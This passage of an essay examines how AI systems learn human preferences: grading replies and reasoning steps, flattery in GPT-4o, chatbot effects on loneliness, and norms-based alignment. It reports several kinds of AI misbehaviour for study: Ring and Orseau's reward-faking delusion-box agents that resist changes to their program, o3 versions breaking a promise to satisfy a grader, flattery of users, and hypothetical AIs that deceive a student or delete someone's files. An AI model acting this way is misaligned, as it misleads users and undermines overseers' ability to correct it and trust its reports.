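Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already answering roughly that way. In the experiment with two games, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it. People trained to calculate regret reported more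 difficulty concentrating in the second game, so fatigue may explain why their training failed.

In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random exit. This could have shown whether people judge luck or decisions, but the results were unclear. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

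The effects of wording are uncertain because each group had only nine or ten people, so one person with an unusual way of comparing clips could have noticeably changed the results. The statistical tests also treated each answer as a separate observation, even though the same few people gave all the answers in a group. The effects of displaying the figures are more certain because they are based on more people.

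People's answers also depend on who they think will act on them. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff, which is the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. They asked people to help improve a self-driving car by comparing clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Some had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

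The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result exposes an assumption in the regret formula, which measures each action against what a perfect agent could achieve afterwards. Two people with the same values who both judge decisions can disagree because one expects the car to make mistakes.

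What people's stated preferences are about therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for them. A person can sincerely rank the same two clips one way by what happened in them and another way by how well the driver chose. An engineer who asks about immediate outcomes and then fits a regret model will learn the wrong rewards, even if people answer honestly.

### Comparing replies

People who rate language models usually compare single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely hides the difference between the models of human preference, because each reply is only one step long. The difference would matter more if raters compared whole conversations. For example, a tutor may make a better decision by asking a question that helps a pupil find the answer, even though giving her the answer has the better immediate outcome.

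Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way developers had trained systems such as ChatGPT makes more sense if raters judge decisions. The developers had treated each reply as a separate task and ignored the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a reply affects what comes next. But if raters have already considered where each reply will lead, choosing the highest-scoring one is right. The code is the same under both interpretations, so we can't tell from the training's success which is correct.

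Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, built a training method on the idea that raters imagine how a reply might continue and what the model could have written instead. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model picks the better of two replies, the smaller of their two main models had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6 percent after this training and 23.9 percent after *direct preference optimisation*, a standard method. But a rival method based on a different theory of human judgement reached 34.7 percent and did better on another test. The training data were also synthetic, so the results show that the method works well but not that human raters think this way.

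If raters apply different standards, it may be impossible to give each reply a single score that fits all their answers. For example, three equally large groups might compare replies X, Y and Z. Those who judge immediate results rank them X, Y, Z, those who judge decisions rank them Y, Z, X, and those who care most about politeness rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of all raters then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, which forms a cycle. In the logistic formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of 0.69. The first two majorities would therefore put X 1.39 ahead of Z, but most raters prefer Z. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that detects finer differences between replies can make this problem worse, because it uncovers more of these cycles.

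### Grading steps and grading answers

Developers can also grade each step of a language model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. These grades may reflect a preference about procedure, depending on why a step gets a high grade.

*Math-Shepherd*, a method published in 2024, popularised grading reasoning steps without human graders. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a model continues from a given step several times, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six out of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. A false statement that the model usually corrects later can therefore score higher than a true one that rarely leads to the right answer. Although the grade is attached to a step, it is a forecast of the answer and involves no preference about procedure. Kim and colleagues object to treating such grades as rewards for the steps themselves,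 because the grades depend on how the reasoning is expected to continue.

For mathematics and programming, developers now often let a program check the final answer, and Kim and colleagues credit this approach with notable progress in both fields. In their own mathematics experiments, they generated eight solutions to each problem and labelled those with correct answers as preferred, which gave about 69,000 pairs. Under this method, a muddled argument that reached the right answer would be preferred to a sound one with an error in the last line.

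A human grader who marks down an invalid step may also be predicting results, because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. To find out, we could show her two solutions with the same correct answer, one sound and the other containing two errors that cancel out. We would tell her that nobody will use her grades for training and that the model will never solve another problem. If she would still give up something to get the sound solution, she cares about how the model reached the answer.

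## What goes wrong when a model ranks the wrong things

The student's essay shows that what a model leaves out can matter a lot. A grader who cares how a language model reached its answer needs a scoring model that accounts for the reasoning as well as the answer.

### The essay in numbers

The earlier comparisons mostly held the text and the student's feelings equal. In practice both would probably differ. An AI that writes alone may produce a better essay than a coached student, and a student who believes she has written something brilliant may feel better than one who knows how hard she had to work. Suppose the four options have these scores out of 10:

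| | Finished essay | How she feels | What she learns along the way | Her authorship and consent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coached | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 29 |
| B: openly ghostwritten | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| C: secretly ghostwritten | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| D: alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

The finished essay is part of the final world state. A model that ranks only this state treats B and C as equal, so it gives an AI no reason to avoid deceiving the student. A model that ranks only experiences puts C, the deception, first. One that judges the trajectory by what the student learns puts A first, and one that ranks only the procedure puts D, the failure, first.

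If all four columns count equally, A ranks first overall, although it ranks first in only one of them. Leaving out a column gives it zero weight, which is a strong claim about what she cares about. Suppose instead that the essay and her feelings each have weight w, while learning and authorship each have weight 1.

A: 12w + 17

C: 18w + 2

C ranks above A only if w is greater than 2.5, so a designer who includes all four columns can get the weights quite wrong and still avoid the deception.

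The tie between B and C is also risky, because any small addition to the score will break it. If a developer adds a hundredth of the score for the student's feelings to the score for the finished essay, C gets 9.09 and B gets 9.05, so the AI would hide its authorship.

### Faking the signal

A designer who wants to rank experiences cannot observe them directly, so she has to rely on reports, such as ratings, which training turns into a reward. Training can then raise the reward without improving the reports, and people can give better reports without feeling any better.

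Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They asked which of four idealised agents would use a *delusion box*, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world and lets the agent rewrite whatever reaches its sensors.

A reinforcement-learning agent would set its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and r the average reward it can earn honestly if it does. Using the box is worth more than p. Acting honestly is worth less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even on the generous assumption that it earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

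p > 1 / (2 − r)

With an average honest reward of 0.5, that is when the agent is two thirds sure that the box exists.

Two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it can feed itself the observations that count as success. Another earns a point for each correct prediction, so it can replace its observations of the world with ones that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world outside. It could still be a bad tutor, since it might learn more about the world by experimenting on the student than by helping her.

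Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified version, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because the box gives it full reward for as long as the program survives. An agent that has faked its reward may therefore still resist anyone who tries to change it.

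The box resembles the experience machine, except that these agents don't have to feel anything. Similarly, an AI trained on a student's ratings could fill in the rating form itself without changing her experience.

### A reply people liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the ChatGPT model GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of the company's own tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on the 28th.

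The ratings may not have caused the problem alone. OpenAI initially judged that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and the rating may be inaccurate if the user clicks out of politeness. But many of the people who liked the update may really have enjoyed being flattered. If so, their ratings were accurate, and the mistake was to score how they felt at that moment and ignore what followed. A hedonist would also call this a mistake, because an enjoyable reply that encourages someone to send a furious email can make the rest of her week worse.

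### Pleasant chats and lonelier months

A large French trial measured both how pleasant people found personal conversations with an AI and how they were doing after a month. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, asked some participants to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that 12,365 adults took part, half in each group. Compared with the control group, the people assigned to talk to an AI rated such conversations as more pleasant, on average, but ended the month lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

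The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), kept these measures separate. One question asked how pleasant the conversations were. Others asked how often participants felt left out, how happy they had been the day before, and how many dinners they had eaten alone that week. Participants also named the payment they would accept to give up AI for a week. The researchers allowed for the possibility that this price would rise even if well-being did not. A company that looked only at ratings and willingness to pay would then think its product was doing people good.

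The harm to a typical participant may have been slight, since the researchers designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and talking about personal problems as a daily assignment may be worse than talking about them when one feels the need. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, but this was a guess.

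Other studies suggest that the answer depends on when researchers ask. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after using a companion app. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, a study of 296 first-semester university students, compared two weeks of contact with a chatbot to two weeks of contact with a fellow student. The chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student were less lonely two weeks later, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person.

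These results count against scoring one conversation at a time, because that misses its effects on the rest of a person's day. For example, a 15-minute chat might make someone feel 2 points better while it lasts, but lead her to skip dinner with a friend, which makes two hours of her evening 1 point worse. The results are not evidence that anything besides experience matters, since loneliness is a feeling.

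Chat: ¼ × 2 = 0.5

Chat and evening: 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1.5

A company that measured only the chat would record an improvement.

### Following the grader

Developers often train language models with an automated grader that scores the models' output. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart.

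Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing a task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that it could finish only with that tool.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24 percent of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

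This method also holds everything else fixed, because the two copies differ only in what the documents taught them. To check it, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model followed the party it had been trained to please. The growth during o3's training was less uniform and varied by evaluation. The percentages also come from unfinished versions of a model, so they do not describe a product that people use.

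*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. It gave the answer it expected to score well instead of the one the user had asked for.

The experiment doesn't show whether such a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. It would behave the same way in either case while a grader is present, but its behaviour might depend on the motive once the grader is gone. So might the honesty of the copy that broke its promise only 9 percent of the time.

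### What the final state leaves out

Ranking final states avoids some of these problems, because flattery does not improve a finished essay. But a designer may forget to score part of the final state, or may care about something that does not affect it.

Suppose an AI has to hand in the student's essay by nine, but the laptop she shares with her flatmate is full, so the AI deletes the flatmate's lecture notes to make room. The missing notes are part of the final state, so a designer who thought of this could have subtracted points for them. If the designer didn't, the AI will delete the notes even to raise the mark from 70 to 71. Now suppose the AI takes the essay's main argument from a classmate's private draft. The essay and the mark may look the same as if the student had come up with the argument herself. Similarly, the finished code in Højmark and colleagues' task may not show that the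 model broke a promise to produce it.

Some side effects are hard to foresee because each task goes well. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising than those who stopped for a day. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI.

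Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet also provides some company, which a score for the spreadsheet doesn't measure. The effect on loneliness was small and the evidence for it only moderately strong (p = 0.03). People who agree to give up AI for an experiment may also make a special effort to see their friends. Even so, an assistant could complete every task perfectly and still leave its user with fewer reasons to talk to other people.

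### Rules and signatures

Adding rules about who decides can prevent the deception in C, but a model that scores only whether those rules are followed ranks a student who fails alone above one who passes with coaching. It rewards following a rule even when the reason for the rule doesn't apply. For example, a hospital might follow a rule of tossing a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney, even though one will die without it and the other can safely wait. That rule is fair when the patients have equal claims, but here the patient who will die has the stronger claim.

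A model may also count something that only looks like a decision. Suppose the AI writes the essay in 200 pieces and asks the student to approve each one. She clicks "yes" 200 times in four minutes, or 1.2 seconds per piece. The log contains 200 human decisions, but the result is much the same as in B. We could test whether her approval matters by inserting 20 obvious mistakes. If she approves them all, her approvals give her no control over the essay.

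The job applicants who strongly preferred a human decision-maker would presumably not be satisfied by one who confirms whatever the AI recommends, but an employer could use the same words to advertise a human who decides and a human who only confirms. A reward for human involvement has to depend on what the human would have done if the AI had recommended something else, and an ordinary record of approvals doesn't contain that information.

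Human review can also fail when reviewers notice a problem but are overruled. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the test results and trial users' reactions were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even if the numbers looked good. A review can be worthwhile even if one warning is overruled, but not if warnings could never stop a release.

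### Who should be in charge?

A public argument in November 2026 shows why a model cannot leave out procedure altogether. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge.

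Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

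Some people want humans in charge because they expect AI to govern badly, or expect the companies that own it to abuse their position. Fifty years of excellent government by AI might change their minds. Others think people are entitled to govern themselves, and could object even if they admitted that the AI's laws were better. The public statements don't show how many people hold each view, because both groups can say that humans should stay in control. We could tell the two groups apart by asking which they would prefer if an AI and an elected parliament were certain to pass the same laws.

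A model that ranks only results would favor handing over power as soon as the AI's expected results were slightly better, and the views of people who object on principle would matter only if their unhappiness affected the results. But a model that ranks only who decides would also rule out self-driving cars, although many passengers care much more about arriving safely than about who steers. Amodei's distinction suggests that the value of deciding depends on what is being decided, so no fixed bonus for human control would be right in both cases.

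### Too many histories

A model that ranks whole trajectories can include all of this, but someone has to teach it which trajectories are better. If writing the essay involves 20 decisions with three options each, there are 3²⁰ possible trajectories, or about 3.5 billion. The student might be willing to compare 50 pairs of them.

The designer therefore has to assume that only certain features matter. With ten yes-or-no features and a separate weight for each, the model has ten numbers to learn. Letting every pair of features interact adds another 45. Giving every combination its own value requires 1,024 in total. The simplest version needs the least data, but it can't represent the preference of the employer who wants the same rule for both applicants.

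Even a simple model may lack the comparisons it needs to identify what a person cares about. In the scored essay case, A beats B and B beats C on both learning and authorship. If the student compares only these three, we can't tell from her answers which of the two she cares about. We could learn more by asking her to compare A with D, which is slightly better on authorship but much worse on learning. A tutor that learned only from A, B and C might conclude that authorship is all that matters and refuse to help her.

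Feedback on long trajectories also arrives slowly. Someone who talks to a chatbot five times a day can give it 140 ratings in 28 days, but she can rate the whole period only once. A developer who wants a lot of data quickly will get mostly ratings of short interactions.

Meanwhile, the person's preferences may change. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. These preferences were self-reported, so people may not have changed whom they actually turned to.

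If the AI is scored on what people want at the end of the month, it can raise its score by changing what they want as well as by serving them better. Scoring it on their preferences at the start of the month avoids this, but ignores anything they have learned since. Some participants may have found that an AI listens better than they expected, and others may have lost the habit of calling a friend.

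### What each remedy has to know

A *richer state* lets the model score facts it had left out, such as who wrote the essay and what the student agreed to. As with the employer who needed to remember her first decision, adding these facts can turn a preference about the past into a reward for the current step. A richer state can also help with the delusion box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends scoring the agent's model of the world instead of the signals that reach its sensors. The agent would then gain nothing by faking the signals, as long as its model represents them as fake.

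This requires an accurate model of the world. The same paper gives the example of someone who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and argues that an agent with such an inaccurate model would have worse problems than faked rewards. But a model that is accurate about pistols can still be wrong about consent, and that error is harder to detect.

*Limits on an outcome goal* require less information, because the designer doesn't need to know how many marks authorship is worth. She could tell the AI to produce the best essay it can while keeping authorship and consent above a minimum. With a minimum of 5, it would choose B; with 7, A; and with 10, D. She still has to put the limit in the right place and notice when the AI crosses it.

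She could also *keep the objectives apart* instead of adding them up. None of the four options is at least as good as another in every column and better in one, so this rules out nothing by itself, and somebody still has to choose. But if the AI shows the student all four sets of scores, C is no longer available, because she can't be secretly deceived about an option the AI has just described to her. Keeping the objectives apart therefore protects her if she chooses, but much less if the AI chooses for her.

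Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each value and changing the weights with the context. A student might want one set of weights when learning and another when filling in a form. They warn that a system might then try to bring about whichever context earns it the most reward, for instance by persuading her that her essay is only a formality.

*Questions that vary procedure and outcome independently* can show what the weights should be. Suppose the student rates four cases out of 10:

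| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| She writes the essay | 9 | 4 |
| The AI writes the essay | 5 | 1 |

Writing it herself adds 4 points to the student's rating if she passes and 3 if she fails. Passing adds 5 points if she writes it and 4 if the AI does. If she had rated only the case where she writes and passes and the case where the AI writes and fails, we would have seen an 8-point gap but not known what caused it. But the designer has to know beforehand which features to vary, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases. The student also has to believe that the cases differ only as described.

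### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose aligning an AI system with the standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences. Affected groups would negotiate and agree on these standards.

On one view, developers already collect evidence about a standard when they ask people to compare two replies. Raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each reply is, which is different from having a preference about their own lives. A rater may approve of a clear explanation of tax law without wanting to read it. On this view, treating the comparisons as a measure of what the rater wants misinterprets them.

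Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another and a system of limited power can't do much damage elsewhere. A general assistant faces harder cases. They think that when someone has to choose between options she can't compare, a good assistant should help her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It should pay attention to her lasting values as well as her latest request, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others.

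In the essay case, the standards for a tutor rule out C and favour A. They may also cover how the AI should answer a student who asks for B at two in the morning but would prefer A on a calmer day. The standards for a ghostwriter would allow B but not C. The designer therefore needs to know which role the AI has, but people use the same chatbot in both roles, even on the same day.

One objection is that a standard people agree on is only another preference, one that a group holds about procedures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept that preferences help people work out the standard, since they object only to making preferences the target. In their hypothetical example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers would favour building the model. But people could agree on a rule that lets copyright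 holders refuse, even if the holders are a small minority.

Another objection is that powerful groups may write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing norms are oppressive, and an AI that faithfully followed such norms would help preserve them. But adding up everyone's preferences has a similar problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single AI optimising the total would concentrate enormous power and would probably end up serving its creators' values. They prefer many systems with different standards, which limits the damage any one system can do but leaves people to settle the conflicts between them.

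Standards can also produce the failure in D. A tutor that must never write sentences for students may refuse to help a student who can't get started. To decide when to relax the rule, the tutor's designers have to know what it is for, so they again have to ask what the student learns and how she fares.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think most proposals concentrate on which values an AI should serve and neglect how using the AI changes those values. They would treat a person's preferences as part of the trajectory and limit the AI's influence on them. For example, the AI should change her preferences only in ways she would endorse on reflection, and not through manipulation.

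The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe already avoids manipulating people, so the two proposals differ mainly in emphasis. Both need a way to tell acceptable changes in people's preferences from unacceptable ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to do this. Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a change isn't enough, because someone who has come to prefer confiding in an AI may also endorse that preference.
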